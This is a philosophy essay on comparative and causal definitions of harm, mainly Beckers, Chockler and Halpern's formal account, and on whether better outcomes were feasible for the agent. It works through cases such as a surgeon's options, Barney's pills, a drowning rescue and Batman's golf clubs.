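# Could the harm have been avoided? Feasibility checks on the outcomes used to judge harm

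## Harm as a comparison with a default

Most definitions of harm are comparative, counting someone as harmed when they fare worse than they would or should have fared. They compare the actual outcome with a better one, and a feasibility check tests whether the agent, meaning whoever acted or failed to act, could have brought about the better one. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "could" means, because almost any bad outcome was avoidable if we imagine an agent with perfect foresight and unlimited means, but almost none was if every circumstance must stay exactly as it was.

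Courts, hospital reviewers and vehicle regulators all have to make judgments of this sort. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) give the most exact treatment of harm. They wanted a formal definition partly because self-driving cars and other autonomous systems lack people's informal grasp of harm. But before anyone can test whether a better outcome was achievable, someone has to specify that outcome.

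### The counterfactual comparative account

The definition of harm with the most defenders is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms a person exactly when that person would have been better off without it. For example, the theft of a commuter's bicycle harms her if she would otherwise have ridden home in comfort. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares how the person fares as a result of the event with how they fare in the possible world that is most like the actual one but where the event does not occur. Hanna means overall harm, the balance of the event's good and bad effects on the person. A vaccination that hurts but prevents a serious disease does no overall harm.

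The counterfactual comparison identifies harm in cases that simpler definitions miss. One simpler definition compares the person's condition with their condition before the event. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness until his mother, who does not want him well, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than he was before the drug, but she has plainly harmed him. The counterfactual comparison counts this as harm because he would have recovered without the drug. Another definition drops the comparison and treats harm as being in a bad state. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, argues against it with a case of Matthew Hanser's, in which a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence. The injury harmed her, although average intelligence is not a bad state. The counterfactual comparison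 again gives the right result, since she would have remained a genius without the injury.

### The golf clubs

The counterfactual comparative account counts some failures to benefit people as harms. In a 2012 example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The gift would have made Robin happy. Robin would have been better off had Batman not kept the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him. Bradley found this implausible because Batman only failed to benefit Robin, which is different from harming him.

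Philosophers dispute how far the problem spreads. Hanna points out that the account does not turn every missing benefit into a harm, because it requires an event without which the person would have been better off. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), who criticize the account, accept this point in *Doing Harm* and illustrate it with an example from Justin Klocksiem. Clark has a $50 bill in his pocket, wonders for no particular reason whether to give it to Jimmy, and decides against it. Had Clark not made that decision, he might have kept dithering or forgotten the matter, and Jimmy would still not have the money. But the reply works only if Jimmy's not receiving the bill is not itself an event. If such non-happenings count as events, the account implies that a person is harmed every time he goes without a benefit. It even implies harm when he receives one, since Jimmy, if given $50, has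 still not received $1,000.

Batman, unlike Clark, had already decided to give the gift, so the same reply is harder to make in his case. Klocksiem has tried two others. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) he argued, on Hanna's reading, that a man who drops his plan to give a present probably never held the plan firmly, so the nearest alternative may still be one in which he keeps the present. Hanna answers that this depends on why he dropped the plan. If he did so because a stranger mocked the present, he might well have given it otherwise. In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Klocksiem granted that Robin suffers a harm but denied that Batman does it. Carlson and colleagues reject this distinction, arguing that anyone who does something that is a harm to another person has harmed that person, just as anyone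 who performs a kick kicks.

Hanna accepts the verdict that most people find odd. He argues that the Joker harms Robin a little and deprives him of the clubs only through Batman's change of mind, so if the Joker's interference harms Robin, Batman's change of mind does too. He suspects that people resist this because they tend to call an act harmful only when they also think it wrong or ill-meant. That may well explain some of the resistance, but the explanation looks strained in a variant that Carlson and colleagues call More Golf. Batman owns two sets of clubs, one superb and one very good, and gives Robin the very good set. If he had not, he would have given Robin the superb one. Robin is far better off than he was, but the account still implies that the gift harmed him.

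Such cases led Bradley to conclude that moral theorists should do without the notion of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble". In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he described the attempts to define harm as "a mess", because the leading account faced counterexamples that seemed fatal and no rival had gained ground. The golf clubs example illustrates one of the two problems he considered very serious. The other is preemption, in which a second cause would have produced the same result if the first had not. Johansson and Risberg want to keep the notion and define harming someone simply as adversely affecting their well-being, though they concede that this definition may be less illuminating than its rivals.

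The argument continues. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, still describes counterfactual accounts as dominant, but argues that they fail in most ordinary cases. In these cases, he holds, it is not true that the victim would have been better off without the harm, and it is also not true that the victim would not have been better off.

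### Causal models

Beckers and colleagues think part of the confusion comes from discussing causes and alternatives without writing down what depends on what. A causal model records these dependencies using variables, each with a list of possible values, and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others.

Take a neighbour who has promised to water a plant. Let W be 1 if he waters it and 0 if he does not, and let P be 1 if the plant lives and 0 if it dies. For the plant one equation is enough:

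P = W

Whether the neighbour waters the plant depends on something the model doesn't explain, such as whether he remembered. The variable U represents this background fact, with the equation W = U. The background facts together make up the context, and once the context is given, the equations determine everything else. If the neighbour forgot, then U = 0, so W = 0 and P = 0, which means the plant gets no water and dies.

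To work out what would have happened otherwise, we intervene on the model by replacing the equation for W with W = 1, leaving the rest of the model and the context unchanged. The equation for the plant now gives P = 1, so the plant would have lived but for the neighbour's omission. Lawyers call this kind of dependence "but-for". It holds here even though the cause is a failure to act.

With an intervention, the modeller lists the options and sets the variable to one of them. Hanna's nearest possible world instead requires a guess about what Batman would most likely have done had he not decided as he did, and this difference matters a good deal for the golf clubs. When Beckers and colleagues translate the counterfactual comparative account into the language of interventions, an action harms the affected person if any option on the list would have left that person better off. If giving Jimmy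 the bill is on the list, Clark harms Jimmy by keeping it, and Clark's dithering no longer changes that. The translated version is therefore harsher than the one Hanna defends, and it makes the objection from failures to benefit about as strong as it can be.

By stipulation, the models' equations also yield exactly one answer to what would have happened in a given context. Wingårdh thinks that question is usually unsettled. Beckers and colleagues regard such deterministic models as sufficient for deciding whether there was harm at all, and use probabilities over contexts only in separate work on how much harm there was. Anyone who applies the method to a real accident or operation first has to defend the equations.

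### The definition, clause by clause

A model of harm adds three elements to a causal model. The first is an outcome variable O, which includes everything that bears on how the affected person fares. The second is a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). The numbers usually express the affected person's own valuation, but Beckers and colleagues allow exceptions. For example, when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the numbers may instead reflect the parent's view of what is good for the child. The third is a default utility d on the same scale. An outcome can count as harm only if its utility is below d.

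Suppose that the agent did x and that the outcome was o. The action harmed the affected person if there is some alternative action x′ for which both of these hold:

- **H1:** u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2:** For some outcome o′ with u(o) < u(o′), doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′. The action, as against the alternative, brought about this outcome instead of a better one.

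A further clause, H3, concerns whether the alternative would have been worse.

H1 compares a result with a standard and doesn't refer to what the agent did, so it would hold just as well if lightning had caused the result. H2 links the result to the action. Beckers and colleagues take its form largely from a definition that the philosopher Thomas Bontly proposed in 2016. Its important words are "rather than", which require anyone who alleges harm to name the alternative they have in mind. A cook's choice of peanut oil made a guest ill rather than well if the alternative is sunflower oil, but it made no difference if the alternative is another brand of peanut oil. In simple models, one checks the causal part by intervening to set the action to x′ and seeing whether o′ results. The full definition also permits a subtler test, required for preemption cases, in which one changes the action while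 keeping some facts as they actually were.

The better outcome in H2 can be worse than the default. Suppose the default is 1, the actual outcome is 0.3, and the best outcome of any alternative is 0.5. Both clauses hold because 0.3 is below both 1 and 0.5, so the action counts as harmful even though the alternative would have fallen well short of the default. Beckers and colleagues say the action caused the person's utility to be *lower than the default* only if the alternative would have matched or exceeded the default.

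In the golf clubs example, Robin's utility might be 0.5 without the clubs and 0.6 with them. H2 holds because Batman's keeping the clubs rather than giving them away caused the outcome worth 0.5 rather than the one worth 0.6. Whether H1 holds depends on the default, d. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be Robin's having no clubs, since nothing in the story entitles him to expect any. Then d is 0.5, the actual outcome is not below it, and Batman has not harmed Robin. The same default gives the right verdict in More Golf, because the very good set puts Robin above it.

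The verdict depends on the background. Suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for many years, and Batman has bought him a set of clubs at the start of every past season. Beckers and colleagues then find it plausible that the default is for Robin to get his clubs. This raises d to 0.6, so H1 holds and the same decision harms Robin.

In their other example, Batman considers tipping his waiter but keeps the money. The model has the same structure as the one for the golf clubs, and the utilities can be the same too. In the United States, a waiter's income depends heavily on tips and he nearly always gets one, so the natural default is that he receives a tip, and Batman has harmed him by keeping the money. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the natural default is that he receives none, so Batman has not harmed him.

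### Who sets the default

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing d. They write that many factors can affect the choice and that reasonable people can disagree about it, which they treat as a merit of the definition. Two people who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may agree about every causal fact but differ over the default. The same is true in another of their examples, where a hospital relies on an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall, and the system misses an operable tumour. The patient's family compares her death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy belong in the comparison.

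Bradley could fairly object that this only moves the problem to the choice of default. The golf clubs and tip cases have the same equations and utilities, so the default alone determines whether there is harm, and a definition with one free setting can match almost any intuition about a case. The objection seems right, because a verdict reached with H1 is only as well supported as the argument for its default. But the definition still helps, because the parties must state which number they disagree about and can check the causal part of their dispute.

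The examples also rest on two different grounds for a default, entitlement and habit. Robin has no *entitlement* to the clubs, whereas the American waiter *almost always gets* his tip. These grounds can lead to different verdicts. An employee whose firm has underpaid her every month for years is entitled to her full wage but has stopped expecting it. This month's short payment harms her if the default follows entitlement, but not if it follows habit. Appealing to entitlement is also a little at odds with the view of Beckers and colleagues that a judgment of harm is morally neutral and applies to forest fires as much as to people. Choosing d will often involve some moral or legal view about what people are owed, whatever one then concludes about blame.

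Neither ground for choosing a default depends on what anyone could have done. A person may be entitled to an outcome, or nearly everyone in her position may enjoy it, even though neither the agent nor anyone else could have brought it about. For example, the obvious default for a hospital patient is to be alive and healthy, but there may have been no way for anyone to achieve that.

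## Why a default that could not be reached does not count

For some diseases, successful surgery only gives the patient some time before the illness returns, and if the surgery fails, the patient dies. Beckers and colleagues use such a case to explain why a definition of harm needs more than a default. The default for this patient, as for everyone, is to be alive and healthy. A successful operation helps to cause an outcome below that default, because she is alive but still ill. If harming people meant causing them to end up below the default, the surgeon would have harmed her. Beckers and colleagues think this "seems wrong".

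The argument that the surgeon harmed the patient changes its comparison partway through. It has to compare operating with not operating to show that the operation caused her condition, but it compares her condition with full health to show that it is bad. Both comparisons are sound, but no single alternative supports the accusation. Without the operation she would have died, which would have been worse for her. Full health would have been better, but nothing the surgeon could do would have achieved it, so the operation did not deprive her of it.

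### Three tests for harm

Suppose full health is worth 1, so d = 1, and the successful operation leaves the patient at 0.4. Without it she would have died, which is worth 0. These numbers are only illustrative, but we can use them to compare three possible tests.

Under the *shortfall test*, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than the default. The *improvement test* also requires that some alternative action would have led to a better outcome than the actual one. The stricter *restoration test* requires that some alternative would have led to an outcome at least as good as the default.

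| Situation (d = 1) | Actual utility | Utility of the alternatives | Shortfall test | Improvement test | Restoration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon operates, and the only alternative is not to operate | 0.4 | 0 | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| The surgeon operates, but a better technique is available | 0.4 | 0 or 0.6 | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| The surgeon makes a careless mistake, and the patient dies | 0 | 0 or 0.4 | Harm | Harm | No harm |

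If the surgeon's only alternative is not to operate, then by the shortfall test alone, operating harms the patient. The test is also defective because refusing to operate would count as harm too, since it would cause the patient's death, which is also below the default. The surgeon would therefore harm the patient either way. A doctor treating any incurable illness would be in the same position, however good the treatment.

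If a better technique, worth 0.6, was available, the verdict on the improvement test changes to harm, because the surgeon's choice of technique left the patient at 0.4 when she could have been at 0.6. It seems right to count this as harm even though the better technique would not have made her healthy. On the restoration test it is not harm, because 0.6 is less than 1.

The case of the careless mistake is the best reason to reject the restoration test as a definition of harm. The surgeon kills a patient who would otherwise have had a period of relief, but by this test has not harmed her, because no available action would have given her full health. The same would be true of anyone whose best attainable condition is below the default, so doctors could never harm patients with incurable illnesses.

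The definition of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* amounts to the improvement test when the model is simple enough that we can just change the action and read off the result. When a case also passes the restoration test, Beckers and colleagues say that the action caused the person's utility to be lower than the default. This narrower case is easy to confuse with harm in general, partly because the paper's introduction describes harm, "roughly speaking", in almost the same words that the formal definition reserves for cases that pass both tests. A reader who relied on the introduction would conclude that the surgeon who passed over the better technique did no harm.

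The "no harm" verdict for the ordinary operation also depends on the model's equations. If the model has a separate variable for "the disease kills the patient", the full definition allows us to remove the operation while holding that variable at "no". The patient might then survive without surgery. In that case the operation could satisfy H2, although no surgeon could have produced that result. The calculations here use a model without that variable, in which untreated disease leads to death.

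### Measuring the harm

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish the surgeon who chose a slightly worse technique from the one who killed the patient. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore give harm an amount. For each outcome o′ that would have come about under an alternative, they calculate

min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)

where o is the actual outcome and "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets. The amount of harm is the largest value that any alternative gives, or 0 if none gives a positive value.

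The harm can be no greater than the improvement that the best achievable outcome would have brought. For the patient whose only alternative was to go without surgery, the calculation is min(1, 0) − 0.4 = −0.4, so the harm is 0. When the better technique was available, the surgeon's choice harmed her by min(1, 0.6) − 0.4 = 0.2, even though she is 0.6 below full health. The careless mistake harmed her by min(1, 0.4) − 0 = 0.4.

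The default also limits the amount of harm. If d were 0.5 and some alternative would have brought the patient to 0.9, the harm would be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the rest of what she missed would count as a benefit the surgeon failed to give. The measure is positive exactly when H1 and H2 both hold, since the smaller of d and u(o′) exceeds u(o) only if both values exceed it.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate both ceilings with a version of the tipping case. Alice's restaurant bill comes to $100, and the custom is to tip 20 percent. Each dollar of the tip is worth 0.01 in utility to the waiter, so the default is 0.2. But Alice has only $5 in her wallet, the restaurant takes tips only in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves the whole $5, she does not harm the waiter, although he gets a quarter of the customary tip. If she leaves $1, she harms him by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she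 had $30, she could reach the default, so leaving $1 would harm him by 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. Leaving $20 would do no harm, even though she could have left more.

In the introduction to the same paper, Beckers and colleagues describe the amount of harm, "roughly speaking", as the difference between the actual utility and the default utility. That is correct only if some alternative would have reached the default. In an appendix proof, they set the default higher than any utility the model can produce, and the harm there is the best reachable utility minus the actual utility.

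They seem to use the rough version again in one of their medical examples. A doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps the patient stable at 0.5, or operate, which cures her completely but has a small probability p of killing her. With d = 1, they give the harm of the medication as 0.5 and the expected harm of the operation as p, measuring both from full health. But a patient who dies in surgery would have had 0.5 with the medication, so by their own definition the operation harmed her by 0.5, and its expected harm is 0.5p. The medication harms a patient only if surgery would have cured her, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). If p is 0.1, the expected harm is 0.05 instead of 0.1 for the operation, and 0.45 instead of 0.5 for the medication. Their conclusion still holds, because the operation is less harmful whenever p is below one half, but a court that based damages on the rough figures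 would award too much.

Another of their examples shows how the ceiling can reduce the number of people counted as harmed. An untreated disease kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. If a doctor gives everyone Treatment 1, it fails in 40 percent of patients and half of those die, or 20 percent of the total. If the default is a cure, all of these deaths are below it. But Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the patients who died, assuming that the two treatments' effects on a patient are independent. So the choice of Treatment 1 harmed 16 percent of all patients. The remaining 4 percent would have died under Treatment 2 and also without treatment, and Beckers and colleagues conclude that Treatment 1 did not harm them. The deaths would look alike, so nobody could tell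 from them which patients were in the 4 percent.

### Barney's pills

The surgeon made one decision, but many outcomes depend on several decisions, and a default that was out of reach for one decision may have been within reach for another. Beckers and colleagues discuss an example from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. Barney has a painful disease and can take Pill A on Monday and Pill B on Tuesday. He believes that Pill A alone will cure him completely and that both pills together will cure him only partly, so he takes only Pill A. In fact, Pill A alone cures him partly, and both pills would have cured him completely. If he had not taken Pill A, nothing he did later would have helped.

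Let A be 1 if Barney takes Pill A and 0 if he doesn't, and likewise for B. Let O be 2 for a complete cure, 1 for a partial cure and 0 for no cure. The equations are:

- O = 2 if A = 1 and B = 1
- O = 1 if A = 1 and B = 0
- O = 0 if A = 0
- B = 1 − A

The last equation reflects Barney's plan to take Pill B only if he had not taken Pill A. In fact A = 1, so B = 0 and O = 1. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the default is a complete cure.

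If Barney had not taken Pill A (A = 0), he would have taken Pill B on Tuesday, but O would still have been 0. O would also have been 0 with B held at its actual value of 0. Every alternative to taking Pill A leaves him worse off, so taking it did not harm him, even though it caused an outcome below the default.

To assess Tuesday's omission, we set B to 1 and leave A at 1, which makes O equal to 2. Leaving out Pill B harmed Barney by min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, and this time an alternative would have reached the default. Beckers and colleagues give a verdict only on Pill A, but this verdict on Pill B follows from their equations. Barney's mistaken belief does not affect either result, unless it somehow made taking Pill B unavailable to him.

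Taking Pill A is not a cause of the harm, even if Barney could have planned on Monday to take both pills and been completely cured. The formal definition of causation excludes superfluous parts from a cause. If someone treats "took A and left out B" as a single choice and compares it with taking both pills, the only difference is in B. Changing B alone is enough for a complete cure, so only the omission of Pill B counts as the cause of the harm.

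Carlson, Johansson and Risberg intended the case as a problem for theories that define harm in two separate steps. The first step is to ask whether the act caused a certain state, and the second is to ask whether the person would have been better off without that state. Pill A caused Barney's partial cure, and he would have been better off without a *partial* cure if the most likely alternative was a complete one. On such theories, then, Pill A harmed him. This is the same mistake as in the argument against the surgeon. The causal step compares taking Pill A with not taking it, while the well-being step compares taking one pill with taking two. H2 rules this out by requiring both comparisons to use the same alternative.

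The waiter's case changes in the same way if one looks at an earlier decision. Alice does him no harm by leaving all of the $5 she has with her. But if she had $30 at home, chose to bring only $5, and would have left $20 had she brought the rest, then that choice harmed the waiter by 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The claim that she "could not have tipped more" is true only of her decision when the bill came, so anyone who checks feasibility has to say which decision they are checking.

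### The disease harmed her, even if the surgeon did not

The patient who survived the operation might well complain that she has still lost her health, whatever options the surgeon had. She is right, and the definition is consistent with her complaint. It applies to events of any kind, so we can use it to assess the disease as well as the operation.

Let D be 1 if she has the disease and S be 1 if the surgeon operates. The surgeon operates only because of the disease, so S = D. Her utility is 1 if D = 0, 0.4 if D = 1 and S = 1, and 0 if D = 1 and S = 0. Setting S to 0 while the disease remains lowers her utility from 0.4 to 0, so the operation did no harm. Setting D to 0 removes both the disease and the operation and raises her utility to 1. The disease therefore harmed her by 0.6 and caused her utility to be lower than the default.

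This result is a good reason for keeping the default at full health. We could also have protected the surgeon by lowering the default to 0.4, since a patient with this disease can hope for no more. The operation would then not count as harm, because its outcome would no longer be below the default, but neither would the disease. If the default depended on what was achievable, it would also have to rise with each better technique, and the disease would become more harmful as medicine improved. It is simpler to let the default represent how people should fare, and to use the comparison with alternatives to account for what the surgeon could have achieved.

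Matthew Hanser's example of two people with equally dim sight makes a similar point. One had normal sight until an accident, and the other was blind until a surgeon's new procedure restored some sight. Most people judge that only the accident victim has suffered a harm. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) explains this by the contrast people have in mind in each case. Without the accident, the first person would see normally, whereas without the procedure, the second would see nothing. On his account, a person has suffered harm if one event rather than another left them worse off, and you have harmed them only if that event was also your action. The surgeon's patient may also have suffered a harm from whatever made her blind, but the surgeon's action did not cause it.

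The disease and the operation are different events, and only the disease harmed the patient, so this reply does not need Klocksiem's distinction between suffering a harm and someone's doing it, which Carlson and colleagues reject. Other people can still harm the patient by preventing her treatment. Northcott holds that someone who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness has harmed you, even though your sight is no worse than before. By the measure in *Quantifying Harm*, a manager who cancelled the patient's operation would have harmed her by 0.4, the gain the operation would have given her.

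However, these amounts are not separate shares of the patient's loss. If the surgeon passed over the technique worth 0.6, that choice harmed her by 0.2, while the disease still harmed her by 0.6. These add up to 0.8, but she is only 0.6 below full health. The harms overlap because it took both the disease and the poor choice of technique to leave her at 0.4, and without the disease nobody would have had to choose a technique.

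A patient might also complain that the operation caused pain and a scar. The outcome variable O already includes the pain, so the 0.4 accounts for it. Beckers and colleagues use a single variable to rule out interventions on separate parts of an outcome. Otherwise one could keep the relief, remove the pain and blame the surgeon for not achieving that result. If a painless operation was possible, it belongs on the list of alternative actions, where someone would have to defend including it.

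The period that O covers still makes a difference. Northcott discusses another of Hanser's examples, the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, whose legs are shattered in an accident and replaced with better bionic ones. Northcott answers that the accident was harmful if we are interested in his well-being just afterwards, and beneficial if we are interested in the longer run. Similarly, the patient may be worse off on the day after surgery than she would have been without it, but much better off over the following year. Ten years later, the operation may make no difference to her condition, because she would be dead either way. So the claim that the surgeon could not have done better must specify a period. For most purposes it is sensible to choose the whole of the life that the operation affected, but a patient whose daughter is getting married in a week could reasonably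 choose a shorter one.

### Heart attacks and forest fires

If harm required that someone could have done better, heart attacks and forest fires would seem never to harm anyone, since they have no options, and that is absurd. The objection matters because philosophers commonly expect a definition of harm to cover more than human action. Bradley included this among his requirements for a theory of harm, and Rabenberg, who reviews the list, finds the requirement unobjectionable.

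The definition compares one value of a variable with another and has no clause about what anyone was able to do. For an action, the other values are the other things the agent might have done. The variable for a heart attack usually has two values, that it happens and that it doesn't. Beckers and colleagues treat a heart attack as a harmful event and its absence as the alternative. If a man dies of a heart attack and would otherwise have lived, the heart attack rather than its absence caused his death rather than his survival. That is enough for harm when the default is to be alive. The disease in the surgery case harmed the patient in the same way.

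Ability matters only when the event being assessed is something a person did or failed to do, because only then does it limit which values belong on the list. Suppose a forest fire destroys a house while the district's only fire crew is fighting another fire, too far away to arrive in time. The fire harmed the owner, since the house would have survived without it. The crew did not harm the owner by failing to come, because nothing they could have done would have saved the house. Whether the harm could have been avoided therefore bears on whether the crew harmed the owner, not on whether the owner was harmed at all.

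Under this reply, ability no longer limits the alternatives, so something else must, or natural events will harm everyone all the time. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it would be "silly" for someone to claim harm from lacking Superman's powers, although without them he cannot leap over tall buildings. The default is enough to avoid that verdict, because nobody's default includes such powers. Ageing is a harder case, because if the default for all people is to be alive and healthy, and a modeller includes "does not age" as a possible value, then ageing harms everyone who lives long enough to become frail. Northcott considers the same worry about science-fiction worlds without ageing or disease, and answers that which alternatives are realistic depends on the context, and that relative to some of them even people with happy lives do suffer harm.

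That may be acceptable for ageing, because calling it a harm rather than only a misfortune has very few practical consequences. It is less acceptable for a surgeon, whose reputation or licence may depend on whether the technique worth 0.6 belonged on the list of alternatives. If the list could depend on what the speaker had in mind, the patient's lawyer could include the technique because a hospital abroad uses it, and the surgeon's lawyer could exclude it because nobody at the surgeon's hospital had ever performed it.

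## Which actions the agent could have taken

People can dispute the list of alternatives even in cases much simpler than surgery. In a case that the philosopher Seana Shiffrin introduced in 1999, Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, accidentally breaking it. Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed Betty because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking anything. But by the counterfactual comparison, the rescue only benefited her, because she would have drowned without it. Klocksiem defends that comparison in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, but he counts the difficulty of explaining how we can harm people while benefiting them among five serious objections to it.

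Beckers and colleagues show that whether an action counts as harmful can depend on which values a single variable can take. Let P be 0 if Veronica does not pull Betty out of the water, and 1 if she pulls her out by the arm and breaks it. If P has no other values, the rescue did no harm, because the only alternative was for Betty to drown. Now suppose P can also be 2, for a rescue that leaves the arm intact. Let drowning be worth 0, rescue with a broken arm 0.9, and rescue unhurt 1. If the default is for Betty to be unhurt, the rescue harmed her by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the default is drowning, the rescue did no harm, whatever else Veronica could have done, because the actual outcome is better than the default.

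Beckers and colleagues call the low default "quite defensible", since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to someone in Betty's position. But with a default of 0, no rescue could count as harming her, even if Veronica ignored a lifebelt at her feet and dragged Betty out over rocks, breaking her legs as well. It was better to leave the surgical patient's default at full health, and it seems better here too to keep the default high and argue about whether P = 2 belongs on the list.

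One better alternative is enough for harm, so adding an option can create or increase harm but never reduce it. Someone who alleges harm will therefore propose more options, and someone who denies it will try to remove them. Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about P = 2. They accept that applying the definition requires guidelines for choosing variables and values, but they do not supply any.

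### Trying and succeeding

The weakest condition on an available action is that it breaks no law of logic or nature. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, argue that this is too weak. No law of nature stops a person without medical training from performing successful brain surgery, since his hands might happen to make the right movements. But nobody would say that he could have saved the patient. Requiring the action to be *likely* rules out the surgery, but it also rules out actions that are available. A lazy father will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday instead of going to his daughter's hockey game, yet he could go, since nothing prevents him and it wouldn't be hard.

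If they tried, the father would get to the game, while the untrained man would almost certainly fail. Brennan and Southwood therefore understand feasibility as a reasonable probability of success, conditional on trying. This *conditional account* covers both physical ability and skill, because a lack of either makes an attempt likely to fail. It leaves open how probable success has to be. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes a threshold of 50 percent for simplicity, but allows that the right figure may be higher or lower.

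To apply the conditional account to the river case, we have to ask what Veronica would have had to do differently. "Rescue Betty without breaking her arm" describes a result rather than an action. Stemplowska similarly distinguishes giving CPR from saving a life, since a person can give CPR and still fail to save the life. A modeller who lists the result as an available action has already assumed that the attempt would succeed. It is safer to list a physical action Veronica could have taken, such as gripping Betty under the shoulders, and then work out what would have followed.

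Suppose the shoulder grip had a 70 percent chance of bringing Betty out unhurt and a 30 percent chance of losing her. By the 50 percent standard, Veronica could have rescued her unhurt. But if pulling on the arm was certain to save her, Veronica was right to do that, because its expected value was 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the shoulder grip. So an agent may be right to reject an option even if it was available and might have turned out better.

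The conditional account has trouble with people who cannot bring themselves to try. Suppose a strong swimmer with a phobia of open water stands frozen on the bank while Betty drowns. On the conditional account, he could have saved her, because he would have reached her if he had tried. Some philosophers have claimed that people can always try. Stemplowska disagrees, and gives the example of an utterly exhausted person who eventually cannot will herself to stay awake. Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this newer theory shares some of the conditional account's problems.

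According to Stemplowska, an action is feasible for someone if some incentive would get them to try it and they would then probably succeed. The incentive need not be one that anybody could really offer. Immortality counts, for example, and the lazy father would presumably get out of bed for it. The swimmer could not have saved Betty if no incentive would have got him into the water. Stemplowska makes an exception when the only reason no incentive would work is that the person thinks the action is wrong. The action is still feasible for that person, so a doctor who refuses on religious grounds to perform an operation could have performed it.

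One might object that this makes too much feasible. Stemplowska considers someone who cannot make herself approach a spider but would do it if her child's happiness were at stake. She replies that this person was able to approach the spider all along, and had only judged that it wasn't worth the effort. This is convincing for reluctance or disgust, but less so for panic. The swimmer might go in after his own daughter because his fear for her drives out his fear of the water. That would show what he can do in that state of mind, which is not the state he was in when he saw Betty. The incentives test probably counts some people as able who were not. (Options open only to a group raise a different problem, because everyone might succeed if they all tried, yet none of them can make the others try.)

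### Options the agent did not know about

Suppose a lifebelt was hanging behind a hedge near the river, and Veronica did not know it was there. If she had tried to throw it to Betty, she would have succeeded. If she had tried to *rescue Betty without hurting her*, she would not have looked behind the hedge. The conditional account's answer therefore depends on how we describe the attempt. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* has a more elaborate definition, on which a person could do something if there is an available schedule of intentions that would lead to it. But it is hard to see how the intention to fetch a lifebelt she did not know about could have been available to Veronica.

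Not knowing what an option would do seems to make it unavailable in some cases but not in others. Barney could have taken Pill B on Tuesday even though he was mistaken about its effects. But suppose a nurse needs an antidote from a cabinet with a three-digit lock and doesn't know that the code is 472. She can enter any three digits, including the right ones, just as Barney could swallow either pill. If "enter 472" counts as one of her options, she harmed the patient by entering 471. Yet most people would say that she could not have opened the cabinet.

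The two descriptions differ partly in her chances of success. Each attempt to open the cabinet would have a one in a thousand chance, far below any reasonable threshold, while an attempt to enter 472 would almost certainly succeed. I doubt there is a rule for choosing the right description in every case. When we ask whether a choice left someone worse off, the narrow description is often good enough, and we can consider the agent's ignorance later, when we decide whether to blame her. When the complaint is that an agent *could have prevented* something, it is fairer to describe the attempt by its aim and ask how likely she was to achieve it with what she knew.

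Time limits the list of possible actions, as skill does. A rope in Veronica's car was no use if Betty would have gone under before Veronica could fetch it. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, the maker of an automated car left out the option of alerting the driver, and the dispute over that option is also about time. Stemplowska thinks feasibility depends on how difficult an action is, not on how costly it is for the person who does it, a distinction she borrows from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult but not costly if you like the friend, while kissing a frog is easy but costly because it is disgusting.

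If she is right, an agent's list of available actions will include sacrifices that few people would demand. Veronica may have been able to save Betty's arm by going into the river herself, at great risk to her life. That would not make it wrong to stay on the bank. Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral, so they could accept that staying there harmed Betty slightly. Anyone who wants to base compensation on a finding of harm will have to decide separately how much the agent should have been willing to sacrifice.

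### What the agent would have done instead

The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg use this case against accounts of harm that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On such an account, the spraying left Batman better off, but almost everyone thinks that the Joker harmed him.

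Beckers and colleagues get this result by allowing a comparison with any of the Joker's options. If Batman's utility is 1 with no tear gas, 0.7 with one eye sprayed and 0.4 with both, and the default is for him to be unharmed, then the Joker harmed him by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 by spraying one eye. What the Joker would otherwise have done makes no difference. He could easily have left Batman alone but, like the father in bed, didn't want to. It would be strange if his readiness to do something worse meant he hadn't harmed Batman.

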